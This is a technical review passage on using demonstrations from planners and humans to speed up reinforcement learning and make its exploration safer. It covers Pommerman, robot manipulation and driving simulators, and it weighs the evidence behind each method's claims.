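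Kartal and colleagues used 75 or 150 rollouts per move. Earlier work on an Atari planner had used 10,000, which would have taken hours in Pommerman's slow simulator. Seventy-five rollouts over six actions is about a dozen per action. That is enough to detect a move that almost always leads to death, but too few for much long-range planning, and the search tree was limited to a depth of 25 steps. The random rollouts probably also made the planner place too few bombs. A simulated player that places a bomb and then moves at random often dies, so the planner undervalues bombing for a player that will search again on its next turn.

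Kartal and colleagues also tested the planner itself as a player. It did fairly well against the built-in player, but took far longer per move than the 100 milliseconds the Pommerman competition allowed. A trained network can choose a move in a few milliseconds, which was a practical reason to transfer the planner's skill to a network.

### How PI-A3C works

The method, *PI-A3C* (planner imitation with A3C), makes use of A3C's parallel design. In the experiments, 24 workers ran at the same time, each with its own game and its own copy of the shared network. Most were ordinary A3C workers. One, three or six of them were demonstrator workers, which ran as follows:

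1. The worker passes the current position to the planner and plays the planner's move. The planner has no access to the network.
2. It also runs the position through its copy of the network and records the probability that the policy gave to the planner's move.
3. It computes the usual A3C loss from the rewards, and adds the cross-entropy between the policy and the planner's moves, averaged over the game, with λ = 1.
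4. It sends the resulting update to the shared network, from which all the workers refresh their copies.

The ordinary workers have λ = 0 and do not use the planner, so it influences them only through the shared network. The planner's moves are off-policy data, but the A3C loss treats them as if the policy had chosen them. Kartal and colleagues call the method on-policy because it stores no old experience.

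The imitation loss applies to only a few workers, so its average weight is well below 1. If one worker in 24 has λ = 1 and all workers contribute equally, the average is 1/24, or about 0.04. A weight of 1 on every update would be large in a game where rewards run from −1 to +1. By the one-state formula λ/Δ from the previous section, it would keep the planner's action at a probability of at least 0.5, however bad the action was.

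The planner is also slow, which dilutes the weight further. If each of k demonstrator workers makes r moves in the time an ordinary worker makes one, the planner's share of all moves is

kr / (kr + 24 − k)

Suppose, for illustration, that a planner with 75 rollouts takes ten times as long per move as the network, and one with 150 rollouts takes twenty times as long. The average weights are then:

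| Demonstrator workers | Rollouts per move | Average imitation weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 75 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 150 | 0.007 |
| 6 | 150 | 0.016 |

These figures are rough, because workers do not all send updates of equal size. They also depend on the planner and the learner visiting the same positions. In a position that only the planner reaches, the learner gets the full weight of 1. But where their games overlap, the pull toward the planner is weak, so the learner can choose a different action once it has good evidence that the action is better.

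### The experiments

The full game was too hard for these experiments, so Kartal and colleagues used two players on an 8×8 board, with a new random layout for each game. The *static* opponent never moved or placed a bomb. The *rule-based* opponent was the simulator's built-in player, which collects power-ups, attacks nearby enemies and avoids blasts well. Training lasted 12 hours against the static opponent and three days against the rule-based one, with three runs per method. The reward curves cover only the ordinary workers, so the planner's games do not inflate them.

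PI-A3C learned faster than plain A3C against both opponents, and against the rule-based one it also reached a better policy. Kartal and colleagues measured the planner by itself over 200 games per setting. Against the static opponent, with 75 rollouts, it won 88 games, killed itself in four and tied 108. Since ties count as −1, its average reward was −0.12. The other averages imply the following numbers of wins, if every game that was not a win scored −1:

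| Opponent | Planner, 75 rollouts | Planner, 150 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Static | −0.12 (88 wins) | −0.08 (92 wins) |
| Rule-based | −0.23 (77 wins) | −0.20 (80 wins) |

Plain A3C did better than the planner against the static opponent and slightly worse against the rule-based one, with an average of −0.27. PI-A3C did better than either of them against both opponents, so it surpassed its demonstrator, which plain behaviour cloning normally can't do. The planner was good at staying alive next to a bomb but bad at finishing off an opponent that stood still, and the learner could learn the first skill from imitation and the second from reward.

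### Quantity and quality of demonstrations

Learning was faster when the planner used 75 rollouts than when it used 150, against both opponents. Kartal and colleagues suggest that the number of demonstrations mattered more than their quality. A faster planner sends more updates, so the other 23 workers learn to explore safely sooner. In another experiment, with 150 rollouts against the rule-based opponent, three demonstrator workers did slightly better than one and about as well as a single demonstrator with 75 rollouts, but six did no better than three.

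The results partly fit this explanation. If doubling the rollouts doubles the time per move, three slow planners supply about one and a half times as many moves as one fast planner, and the two arrangements performed about equally. But six slow planners supply three times as many moves as one fast planner and brought no further benefit. Either the learner already had enough demonstrations, or losing three ordinary workers cancelled out the gain from the extra ones.

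There is also little evidence that the slower planner was much better. Doubling the rollouts brought four extra wins in 200 games against one opponent and three against the other. Two identical planners with a win rate of about 44 per cent would often differ by ten wins over 200 games. The two demonstrators were therefore nearly equal in strength, so it is no surprise that the faster one was more useful. A slower but much stronger demonstrator might have given a different result.

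The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of the imitation weight. A planner that makes twice as many moves also has about twice the influence on the shared network. A run with 150 rollouts and λ = 2 would have halved the number of demonstrations while keeping their total influence about the same. Kartal and colleagues did not tune λ, so the fast planner may have produced better results because the effective weight was too low for the slow one.

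Two other results suggest that the quality of the demonstrations does matter. In the 2018 experiments, the learner with 75 rollouts improved faster, but the one with 150 had reached a similar or slightly better policy by the end of training. The 2019 papers report no improvement from the extra rollouts, and sometimes a worse result. In another variant, using the learner's own policy in the planner's rollouts instead of random moves sped up learning on average, although running the network at every simulated step presumably made the planner slower. The results of this variant also varied more between runs. With only three runs per method, neither finding is strong evidence. A weak planner seems to have been good enough, and frequent demonstrations probably helped early in training, but the experiments do not show that the number of demonstrations matters more than their quality.

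### The claim of safer exploration

*Safer Deep RL with Shallow MCTS* states that imitating the planner led to fewer training episodes with suicides. The 2018 paper makes the same claim, and Meisheri, Shelke and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating Training in Pommerman with Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, repeated it as an established benefit of the method. But the papers support it with reward curves and don't report how many suicides occurred during training.

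Reward is a poor measure of how often a player kills itself because the game penalizes a tie as much as a suicide. Against the static opponent, the planner earned less reward than trained A3C and ranked last, although it killed itself in only 2 per cent of games.

The reward curves against the static opponent give an upper limit on the suicide rate. A static opponent cannot kill anyone, so every game ends in a win, a suicide or a tie. If the average reward is R, the learner wins a fraction (1 + R)/2 of its games and kills itself in at most (1 − R)/2 of them. At a reward of 0.8, suicides make up at most 10 per cent of games. At −0.12, the limit is 56 per cent, which is too high to be informative. High reward therefore shows that a learner has become fairly safe, but only late in training, after most of the harmful exploration has happened. Against the rule-based opponent, the learner can also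 die from the opponent's bombs and win because of the opponent's mistakes, so the reward is even harder to interpret.

The claim is still plausible. The planner rarely killed itself, the cross-entropy loss made the learner more likely to choose the planner's moves, and a learner that wins sooner has to survive its own bombs sooner. But the size of the effect is unknown, and the design limits how large it could be early in training. A takeover protects each demonstrator worker from the first move onward, but when there is only one such worker, the other 23 start with an untrained policy and become safer only as the shared network learns.

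The emphasis changed between the two 2019 papers. The April abstract presents the demonstrator as a way to avoid catastrophic events. In October, Kartal and colleagues say the purpose is to improve *sample efficiency*, meaning how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience, and the experiments were better suited to that aim.

The planner also needs a simulator to try out its moves. If the simulator is accurate, the learner can make its fatal mistakes there without harming anyone. The method is therefore most useful for preventing real harm when the simulator is accurate for a few steps ahead but not good enough to train in, or when training has to continue on the real system. In 2018, Kartal and colleagues suggested learning a model of the environment when no simulator is available, but the planner could then foresee a danger only if the learned model included it.

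All three papers present the framework as open to other demonstrators, and the 2019 papers explicitly include humans, but the experiments used only the planner. A human would make the dilution much worse. If a person chose one move per second while 23 workers each made 100, the person would supply one move in 2,301, and the average imitation weight would be about 0.0004. A person would also tire of watching a game in which most moves don't matter, so a human version would need some way to choose when to ask the person for a move.

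### Asking for help near danger

The planner chose every move in a demonstrator worker's game, including during long stretches with no bomb nearby. Kartal and colleagues proposed calling the planner only when a bomb was about to explode or an enemy was close. Their 2018 paper already included an end-of-game auxiliary task, *terminal prediction*, that might serve as the trigger.

For a game that lasts N steps, the target at step i is i/N, so it rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. The loss is the squared difference between the target and the network's estimate, averaged over the game. Adding this loss to A3C sped up learning and produced better policies against both opponents, and adding the planner's imitation loss as well made learning faster still. *Terminal Prediction as an Auxiliary Task for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents the task by itself, as a way to help the network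 learn useful features.

Kartal and colleagues suggested as future work that the planner take over when the estimate is near 1, which could signal a possible suicide. But the target also approaches 1 before a win or an 800-step tie. It is 0.5 ten steps into a game that ends in suicide at step 20, and also 0.5 halfway through an 800-step game with no danger. They acknowledged that the estimates become reliable only after a warm-up period. The learner would probably kill itself often during that period.

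Several of the same researchers next tried using the learner's uncertainty to decide when the demonstrator should act. In *Uncertainty-Aware Action Advising for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Da Silva, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2020), the network has several output heads that each estimate the future reward. The heads start from different random values and converge with more training data, so low variance between their estimates indicates a familiar state. If five heads value an action at 0.9, 0.4, 0.1, −0.4 and −0.5, the variance is about 0.27. If they all lie between 0.4 and 0.6, it is below 0.01. The learner averages this variance over the actions and asks the demonstrator to act when the average is above about 0.1.

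Da Silva and colleagues tested the method with five heads in a small grid with holes and in the Atari game Pong. In the grid, the demonstrator was an optimal policy with a budget of 700 steps, and the learner stopped asking for advice before using up the budget. The method did as well as *importance advising*, in which the demonstrator steps in when its own values for the best and worst actions are far apart, and used less advice. In Pong, with a trained A3C network as the demonstrator, the method did better than importance advising, randomly timed advice and no advice.

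This method relies on takeovers and has no imitation loss. The learner trains on the result as usual, so if a suggested action turns out badly, training can make the learner less likely to choose it. Da Silva and colleagues suggested a loss that would move the learner toward the demonstrated behaviour faster. Their reported rewards come from separate test games with exploration switched off, so they do not show how many times the learner fell into a hole during training.

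Uncertainty is also an imperfect measure of danger. A learner may be uncertain in a state where every action is harmless, and use up advice there. It may also be confident and wrong if all the heads have learned the same mistake. Importance advising measures danger more closely, but it needs a demonstrator that has action values and watches every step.

Later work refined when the learner asks for advice. Sahir and Das (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had the learner build a model of the demonstrator, so that it could reuse old advice and ask again only when both it and the model were uncertain. They reported that this may improve learning in several Atari games. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Aware Training for Agent-Agnostic Action Advising in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a half-trained learner is bad at judging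 when it needs help. They instead based requests on how similar states are according to a separate proxy model, and reported much faster learning than with earlier methods. A learner can also ask when its policy has high entropy, as in some later work with vision-language models.

### Action filters

Other Pommerman researchers dealt with suicide more directly, by writing code that blocks fatal moves. For each possible action, Gao and colleagues' filter calculates how many steps the player would then need to reach a cell outside the range of every bomb, and how long it would have before the first relevant bomb explodes. The filter allows the action only if the player has enough time to reach safety. For example, if a bomb will explode in three steps, the filter allows a move that leaves the player two steps from safety and blocks one that leaves it four steps away. When the board is fully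 visible and neither bombs nor opponents move, the filter never blocks the best action.

Gao and colleagues trained PPO on the full-size board against static opponents, with extra rewards for useful acts such as blasting wood. Without the filter, the learner had not won a single game after five days and 5,000 rounds of 80 games each. Adding the filter let it learn to win, and the resulting player won about 40 per cent of games against three built-in players, where an equally strong player would win about 25 per cent.

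*Skynet* (Gao, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, 2019), which came second among the learning agents in a Pommerman competition at the NeurIPS 2018 conference, used an earlier and cruder filter. The filter also stopped players from placing bombs near a teammate. Together, the filter and network took about 3 milliseconds per move.

Meisheri and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how filtering compares with learning. They cloned the built-in player from 50,000 games and then trained the clone with PPO for another 100,000, with a filter active in 30 per cent of the training games. They tested both policies over about 1,000 games per opponent, with and without the filter. The table gives the percentage of games lost:

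| Policy | Static opponents, no filter | Static opponents, filter | Built-in player, no filter | Built-in player, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 15.6 | 0.9 | 41.8 | 9.9 |
| Clone, then PPO | 13.8 | 0.3 | 37.9 | 7.9 |

Static opponents place no bombs, so the losing team's own bombs caused every loss in the first two columns. Reinforcement learning reduced these losses by less than two percentage points, while the filter removed nearly all of them. The filter didn't make the players passive, since the PPO policy's wins against the built-in player rose from 34.7 to 62.2 per cent. These results are for finished policies, but they are much closer to a count of suicides than any reward curve is.

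After 100,000 games with partial filtering, the policy still often killed itself once the filter was turned off. A filter blocks fatal moves but does not teach the learner to avoid them. An imitation loss does teach this, though it does not block any moves. Meisheri and colleagues also trained a second learner with PPO but without the filter, the extra rewards or the gradual increase in the opponents' difficulty, and it stopped placing bombs. Because all three aids were removed together, this result cannot be attributed to the missing filter alone.

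A filter like this depends on the game having simple, known rules, because somebody has to write down in advance how a player can die. *Skynet*'s version treated moving bombs as stationary, and Gao and colleagues had to treat unseen parts of the board as walls. The planner doesn't need these handwritten rules, because it identifies fatal moves when its simulated players die.

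## Recorded human demonstrations in robot manipulation

The planner in Pommerman could suggest a move in any position because it had a simulator to search. With robots, it is more common to record people doing the task before training starts and use the recordings throughout. The demonstrators don't have to be available while the robot learns, but distribution shift is a problem again because the robot can reach states that the recordings don't cover. In those states, the imitation loss can influence the robot only through what the network generalises from similar states.

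### A decaying demonstration term for robot hands

Rajeswaran, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Complex Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning and Demonstrations*, trained a simulated five-fingered hand with 24 joints on four tasks: carrying a ball to a target, turning a pen in the hand, opening a latched door and hammering in a nail. When rewarded only for finishing the task, a learner that explored at random failed at all of them except the pen task.

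Each task had 25 successful demonstrations. For three of the tasks, people wore a sensor glove and worked in virtual reality, where dropping a hammer does no damage. Turning a pen was too difficult for people who couldn't feel it, so the demonstrations for that task came from a network trained at length on a detailed reward. Random noise was added to the joints at every step so that the recordings included states slightly off the demonstrator's path, to reduce distribution shift.

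Their method, *DAPG* (demonstration augmented policy gradient), starts with behaviour cloning. The clones usually failed. The hammering clone, for example, often picked up the hammer but seldom swung it near the nail. Reinforcement learning then continues from the clone with the gradient

g = Σ_π ∇ log π(a|s) · A(s, a) + Σ_D ∇ log π(a|s) · w_k, where w_k = 0.1 · 0.95^k · max A

The first sum runs over the learner's own experience and the second over the recordings. The second sum is the gradient of an imitation loss with weight w_k, where k is the number of iterations so far and max A is the largest advantage in the learner's latest batch. Using max A keeps the two sums in proportion whatever the scale of the rewards, and the factor 0.95^k halves the weight about every 13.5 iterations. Rajeswaran and colleagues kept using the demonstrations after cloning because different parts of them become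 useful at different times. For example, a recording of a hammer swing is little help until the learner can hold the hammer.

The table gives the number of iterations each method needed to reach a 90 per cent success rate. DAPG received a reward only for finishing the task, while the learner without demonstrations received a detailed reward written by hand for each task.

| Task | DAPG | No demonstrations | Speed-up |
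|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 52 | 880 | 17× |
| Hammer | 55 | 448 | 8× |
| Door | 42 | 146 | 3.5× |
| Pen | 30 | 864 | 29× |

Each iteration consists of 200 two-second attempts, so DAPG needed between 3.3 and 6.1 hours of simulated robot time, compared with 16 to 98 hours without demonstrations. The paper's text reports a speed-up of almost 30 times for the ball task, but these figures give that speed-up for the pen task, whose demonstrator was a network that had itself needed long training. The largest speed-up from human recordings was 17 times. Some of that may come from the initial cloning alone, because the learner used for comparison had no demonstrations.

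The added term gives every recorded action the same weight, so only the decay limits the damage from a bad action. This risk was small with 25 successful demonstrations per task. When the learners reached 90 per cent success, the decay factor 0.95^k was still 0.21 in the pen task and 0.06 in the hammer task.

Rajeswaran and colleagues asked whether the movements learned without demonstrations would be safe on a physical hand. They examined the movements and found them erratic, with odd grips. They also varied the mass and size of the ball, and the policies trained with DAPG performed better. Both tests examined finished policies, and the study does not report the number of drops or collisions during training. A follow-up, *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), used DAPG to speed up learning on real hardware.

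### The Q-filter

A weight that decays with the number of iterations falls everywhere at once, including in states where the learner is still much worse than the person. Nair and colleagues decided state by state instead. They built on DDPG, an actor-critic method whose policy outputs a single action for each state. Its critic estimates Q(s, a), and training moves the policy's action in whichever direction raises that estimate. The critic can learn from off-policy data, so each batch combined 1,024 of the learner's own steps with 128 steps from the recordings. For the recorded steps they added

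L_IM = Σ ‖π(s) − a_D‖² · 1[Q(s, a_D) > Q(s, π(s))]

The bracket is the *Q-filter*. It equals 1 if the critic rates the human's action above the learner's, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a gripper has to move down to a block, and the action is how far it moves. The human demonstrator moved 2 cm, which leads to success 80 per cent of the time. Moving 2.5 cm would succeed 90 per cent of the time, while moving 4 cm would drive the fingers into the table and succeed 10 per cent of the time. If success is worth 1, the true Q-values of these three actions are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1.

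| Critic | Learner's action | Estimate for the human's action | Estimate for the learner's action | Imitation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 4 cm | 0.80 | 0.10 | (4 − 2)² = 4 |
| Accurate | 2.5 cm | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 (0.25 without the filter) |
| Untrained | 4 cm | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0 (4 without the filter) |

In the first row, an imitation update with a step size of 0.1 moves the learner's action from 4 to 3.6 cm, and further updates bring it closer to 2 cm. In the second row, the learner's action is already better than the demonstrated one, so the filter leaves it unchanged. Without the filter, the same update would move the action back to 2.4 cm.

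The third row shows the filter at the start of training, when the critic's estimates are arbitrary. Here the estimate happens to be higher for the learner's action, so the filter removes the imitation loss just as the learner is about to hit the table. An untrained critic will get such comparisons wrong about half the time. It will also make similar errors in similar states, so the filter can remove the loss for a whole stretch of the task.

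If the critic wrongly rates a 4 cm movement above the human's 2 cm one, its estimates can be corrected after the gripper hits the table. Training on the recordings is safer, because it raises the estimate for 2 cm towards 0.8, which switches the imitation loss back on. This works only if the estimate for 4 cm stays low. If the recorded movements range from 1.8 to 2.2 cm and the longer ones did slightly better, a critic that extends the trend in a straight line will rate 4 cm at 1.2. The opposite error, leaving the loss on when the learner's action is better, reduces performance only slightly as long as the human's action was safe. Applying the loss everywhere until the critic has trained on some experience would therefore be safer, although the learner would copy more human mistakes in the meantime.

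Nair and colleagues cloned a policy and then switched to reinforcement learning without an imitation loss. The untrained critic's poor value estimates destroyed the cloned policy within the first epoch. Training the critic on stored data first did not help, because that data did not show what the learner itself would do.

### Stacking blocks

In the main test, a simulated robot arm had to build a tower of blocks, with the first block already in place. Nair and colleagues recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality. They rejected more than half of their attempts because the tower fell when they let go of a block, and some of those they kept include dropped blocks. In another task, sliding a puck to a target out of reach, only 7 of the 100 demonstrations succeeded. The learner could still use the other 93 because of *hindsight experience replay*, which stores a second copy of each failed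 attempt with the object's final position as the goal, so that the copy counts as a success.

The table shows success rates in per cent. For the results in the "resets" column, some training attempts began from a state in the middle of a demonstration, which is easy to set up in a simulator but hard with a physical robot.

| Blocks | Reward | Q-filter | Q-filter and resets | Clone | Clone, then reinforcement learning |
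|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Whole tower | 99 | 97 | 65 | 65 |
| 3 | Whole tower | 99 | 89 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Whole tower | 1 | 54 | – | – |
| 4 | Each block | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | Each block | 49 | 50 | – | – |
| 6 | Each block | 4 | 32 | – | – |

Reinforcement learning without demonstrations scored 0 wherever it was tried. Each figure is the median across runs of each run's best success rate. Each method had only two runs each for four and five blocks and one for six, so the last row is anecdotal.

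Removing the imitation loss hurt learning more than removing the filter. Without the loss, the learner took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks and never completed the longer tasks, even though every batch still included the recordings. Without the filter, it also learned to stack three blocks more slowly, but the results on taller towers were mixed. Nair and colleagues suggest that a reward for each block makes the learner depend less on the demonstrations, so flaws in them matter less.

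In the four-block task, the learner without an imitation loss placed one more block and then stopped, because another attempt might knock down what it had already built. The learner with the imitation loss kept going. Imitation made it take a risk that reward had taught it to avoid, whereas researchers working on Pommerman hoped imitation would make the learner more careful. The imitation loss may well have increased the number of collapsed towers during training, but nobody counted them.

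Much of the exploration also did not depend on the imitation loss. At each step, the learner replaced its action with a random one with probability 0.1. The arm received 50 commands a second, so about five times a second it moved toward a random point in a 10 cm cube around the gripper. Learning to move one block to a target took about a million steps, or nearly six hours of robot time, and included roughly 100,000 random commands. Even perfect imitation of the human would not have prevented these. DAPG explores by sampling from its policy, so the demonstrations do affect which actions its learner tries.

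### Loosening a constraint

Jing, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations under Soft Expert Guidance*, objected to adding demonstrations to the loss at all when the demonstrator is imperfect. A fixed penalty for differing from the demonstrator helps early on, but later holds the learner back. They replaced it with a limit:

D(π, demonstrator) ≤ d_k, where d_{k+1} = (1 + ε) · d_k

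D compares how often the learner and the demonstrator reach each state and take each action there. While D is within the limit, the demonstrations have no effect and the learner follows reward alone. If D is so far above the limit that no small update could bring it below, the algorithm ignores reward and only reduces D. This usually happens at the start, when the policy is random.

In Du and colleagues' example, reward is highest at θ = 10 and the demonstrator is at θ = 0. A fixed penalty with a weight of 1 stops the learner at 5. Under the constraint θ² ≤ d, the learner stops at √d, so it can move further as d grows and reaches 10 when d is 100.

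Jing and colleagues prove that some finite limit always allows the best policy. This guarantee is weak because a loose enough limit allows any policy, and the proof cannot be used to choose the limit. Gradually loosening the limit is meant to avoid having to guess it. With ε = 0.002, one of the values they tested, the limit doubles about every 350 updates. In their experiments with a simulated running robot, a fixed limit reduced the final score when it was too tight and made the demonstrations useless when it was too loose. Gradual loosening generally did better than a fixed limit in these experiments.

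They also compared methods on six simulated control tasks, using one recorded run from a half-trained network as the demonstration. On the hardest task, a four-legged walker, the demonstration scored 1,942 and the constraint method reached 2,646. A fixed penalty ended at −3,711, a decaying penalty at −117, and cloning followed by reinforcement learning at −5,377. No human took part and none of the tasks involved handling objects, so the result supports the method for imperfect demonstrators in general more than for people. The scores measure reward and don't count falls. The limit loosens on a schedule, as a decaying weight does, whether or not the learner has become safer.

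### Estimating each demonstrator's skill

Large collections of recordings usually come from many people, and some of them are much better at the task than others. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, used the one thing such a dataset nearly always includes, which is who recorded what. Their method, ILEED, assumes that person i acts as

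π_i(a|s) = ρ_i · π(a|s) + (1 − ρ_i)/n

where π is the good policy that the learner is looking for, n is the number of actions and ρ_i is the person's expertise. At 1 the person follows π exactly, and at 0 they choose at random. For continuous actions, low expertise means a wider spread around the good action. Training searches for the policy and the expertise levels that together make the recordings most probable.

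Suppose a demonstrator has four possible actions and takes one to which the policy gives a probability of 0.01. In plain behaviour cloning, the loss falls at a rate of 1/0.01, or 100, as that probability rises, so one strange action has a large effect on the policy. Under ILEED the rate is ρ/(ρπ + (1 − ρ)/n), where ρ is the demonstrator's expertise, π is the policy's probability for the action and n is the number of actions. The rate is about 43 for an expertise of 0.95 and about 1 for an expertise of 0.2. An unexpected action therefore still has a large effect on the policy when an expert takes it, but almost none when a novice does.

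Beliaev and colleagues tested this on recordings of six people using a robot arm to put a square nut on a rod. An earlier study had grouped them into two "worse", two "okay" and two "better" operators. The table compares success rates with those of a behaviour-cloning network with a memory of earlier steps.

| Recordings used | Cloning | ILEED | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
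| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All six people | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0 |

The method helped most within groups of operators of similar skill and made no difference with data from all six people. If it worked by telling good operators from bad ones, it should have helped most when the data mixed the two. The averages come from three runs each and vary by several points, so the pattern may be partly chance, but the gains could also come from something other than the expertise estimates, such as a greater tolerance of odd actions. Chess endgames provide better evidence that the estimates reflect skill. There, the estimated expertise of five groups of players rose in the same order as their ratings, although only from 0.921 to 0.933.

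ILEED uses no reward and never acts during training, so it does no harmful exploration. It also cannot detect a mistake that everyone in the dataset makes. Sagheb and Losey (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* that ILEED treats consistent actions as a sign of quality. Their method, Counter-BC, allows training to shift each recorded action within a chosen radius to make the resulting policy as simple and decisive as possible. If a person aims at an air-hockey puck and sometimes narrowly misses, the robot can learn to hit it every time. They tested the method with recordings from 20 people, including air hockey on a real robot arm. Counter-BC handles slips around a shared intention, but it does not correct mistakes larger than the radius.

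In *Imitating the Imperfect*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) drop the assumption that bad actions are random. In their model, each demonstrator's data mix steps from one good policy and one bad policy, in unknown proportions. A classifier learns to predict which demonstrator produced each step. Suppose Anna and Ben recorded equal numbers of steps, and 90 per cent of Anna's are good but only 10 per cent of Ben's. A good step then comes from Anna with probability 0.9, and a bad one with probability 0.1. If the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 that a step is Anna's, the step is almost certainly good. If it gives 0.5, the step has an even chance of being good.

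The share of good steps from each demonstrator is unknown at first, so the method starts with random guesses, scores every step, recalculates the shares from those scores, and repeats. This separates the steps into two groups but does not identify which group is good, so an expert checks a few examples. Reinforcement learning then uses the score as its reward, in place of an imitation loss, and the scoring network continues to train on the learner's own behaviour.

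Pan and colleagues tested this on four simulated locomotion tasks with six artificial demonstrators. Each demonstrator mixed steps from an early and a final version of a trained network. A demonstrator's share of good steps was between 10 and 90 per cent in one test and between 5 and 15 per cent in the other. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Bad policy | Good policy | Pan, 10–90% | ILEED, 10–90% | Pan, 5–15% | ILEED, 5–15% |
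|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,266 | 6,766 | 6,085 | 1,428 | 5,932 | 1,377 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,030 | 15,948 | 8,751 | 1,526 | 7,335 | 3,768 |
| Swimmer | 42 | 340 | 305 | 17 | 195 | 34 |
| Walker2d | 554 | 5,639 | 3,959 | 440 | 2,962 | 605 |

In the first test, the method recovered most of the good policy's performance in three of the four tasks, even though half the data were bad. The comparison with ILEED is somewhat unfair, because ILEED learns only from the recordings, while the new method also practises in the simulator for three million steps. The new method also depends on knowing roughly how much of the data is good. In the second test, Pan and colleagues set the algorithm to treat the top-scoring 10 per cent of steps as good, which was the true share. When they set it to 15 per cent instead, the reward on Ant fell from 5,932 to 3,663, and at 20 per cent it fell to 1,757.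 Underestimating the share did little harm, so a low guess would be sensible when the true share is unknown. They measured reward and label accuracy, and the tables do not include falls during the three million practice steps.

### Current practice on real robots

Many recent robot policies are *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Researchers usually train them first to imitate large sets of demonstrations, then improve them with reinforcement learning on the robot itself. As *RL Token* (2026) notes, every attempt on a real robot takes time and wears down the hardware, so researchers have a strong incentive to keep using the demonstrations.

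*ConRFT* (2025) first trains on a small set of demonstrations, combining an imitation loss (behaviour cloning) with Q-learning. It then continues training on the robot with the same kind of combined loss while a person stands by to intervene. Across eight tasks, it reached an average success rate of 96.3 per cent after 45 to 90 minutes on the robot. *Robo-Dopamine* (2025) used the same algorithm with 20 to 30 demonstrations per task and lowered the weight on imitation during the robot phase, much as DAPG had done in simulation eight years earlier.

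*ConRFT* reports a 144 per cent improvement over earlier supervised methods, which implies that those methods succeeded about 39 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that practising on the robot helps, but it does not isolate the effect of the imitation loss, which would require a comparison with the same training without that loss. The tasks were also short, and *RL Token* points out that ConRFT chooses one action at a time instead of planning a sequence of movements.

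In *Improving Vision-Language-Action Model with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), demonstrations made up half of each training batch on a real arm and served as experience for reinforcement learning. Success at picking up eggplants or carrots rose from 35 to 80 per cent in about an hour. Nair and colleagues found that long tasks required an imitation loss as well as demonstrations in the batch, but picking up one vegetable is a short task. *HiL-ResRL* (2026) keeps the cloned model and trains a second policy to correct its actions, with human guidance during training. It reports success rates above 95 per cent after an hour and a half on real robots.

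*ConRFT* and *HiL-ResRL* both describe the human's role as ensuring safe exploration, but neither abstract gives the number of collisions, drops or damaged parts. The results they report are success rates, training times and, for *ConRFT*, the length of attempts. Safety counts would be easier to collect on a real robot than in most simulators, since somebody is already watching. They would need careful interpretation, because a low count could reflect either what the robot learned from the demonstrations or an attentive person at the controls.

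## Human drivers who take over during training

Studies of real robots seldom count the damage done during training, but driving simulators can easily count collisions. A person sits at a steering wheel, watches the learning agent drive, and takes control when a crash looks likely. The person's steering and braking become training data.

A takeover prevents an imminent crash, even if the learner learns nothing from it. It also gives an example of what to do, which can change how the learner drives later without supervision. *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving* (2021) defines "intervention" as the human's decision to take control and "demonstration" as the driving that follows. Most results don't separate the two effects, because either could explain a low number of collisions.

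In the strip game, suppose a person takes control whenever the learner on square 1 tries to step left, and walks the counter to the prize. The learner never falls into the pit, even in its first game. But every game ends with a reward of +1, so every move has an advantage of 0 and training does not make the learner more likely to move right. Without the person, it would fall in as often as before.

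### EGPO

Peng, Li and colleagues introduced EGPO in *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (2021). They tested it in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates roads with traffic, cones and warning triangles. The learner earns reward for progress along its route and 20 more for arriving. Each collision adds 1 to a separate count called the cost.

In the main experiments, the demonstrator was a network trained at length with a penalty for collisions. A person took its place in one further test. The network took over when it assigned too low a probability to the learner's action. A rule that triggered takeovers whenever the car came too close to a vehicle or the edge of the road gave a test success rate of 0.57, compared with 0.85 for the probability rule.

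The underlying algorithm is SAC (soft actor-critic), an off-policy method that trains the policy to choose actions the critic rates highly while keeping some randomness. EGPO adds a term to the critic's loss on takeover steps:

L_critic = prediction error + β · [Q(s, a_L) − Q(s, a_D)]

where a_L is an action drawn from the learner's policy, a_D is the demonstrator's action and β is 3. Minimising this lowers the critic's estimate for the learner's action and raises it for the demonstrator's. The policy then moves toward the demonstrator's action because the critic prefers it.

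EGPO therefore has no direct imitation loss, because no term compares the policy with the demonstrator's action. The critic also learns from the rewards that follow, which can partly offset the higher value it gives to the demonstrator's actions. Removing the extra term lowered test success only from 0.85 to 0.80, so most of the benefit came from other parts of the method. The takeover steps also serve as ordinary experience. To limit takeovers, EGPO trains a second critic to predict them and gives the policy a penalty that grows while the average number per episode exceeds 20.

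### HACO

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, put a person at the wheel in all their main experiments and removed the reward. Their method, HACO, trains the critic with

L_critic = [y − Q(s, a)]² + I · [Q(s, a_L) − Q(s, a_H)]

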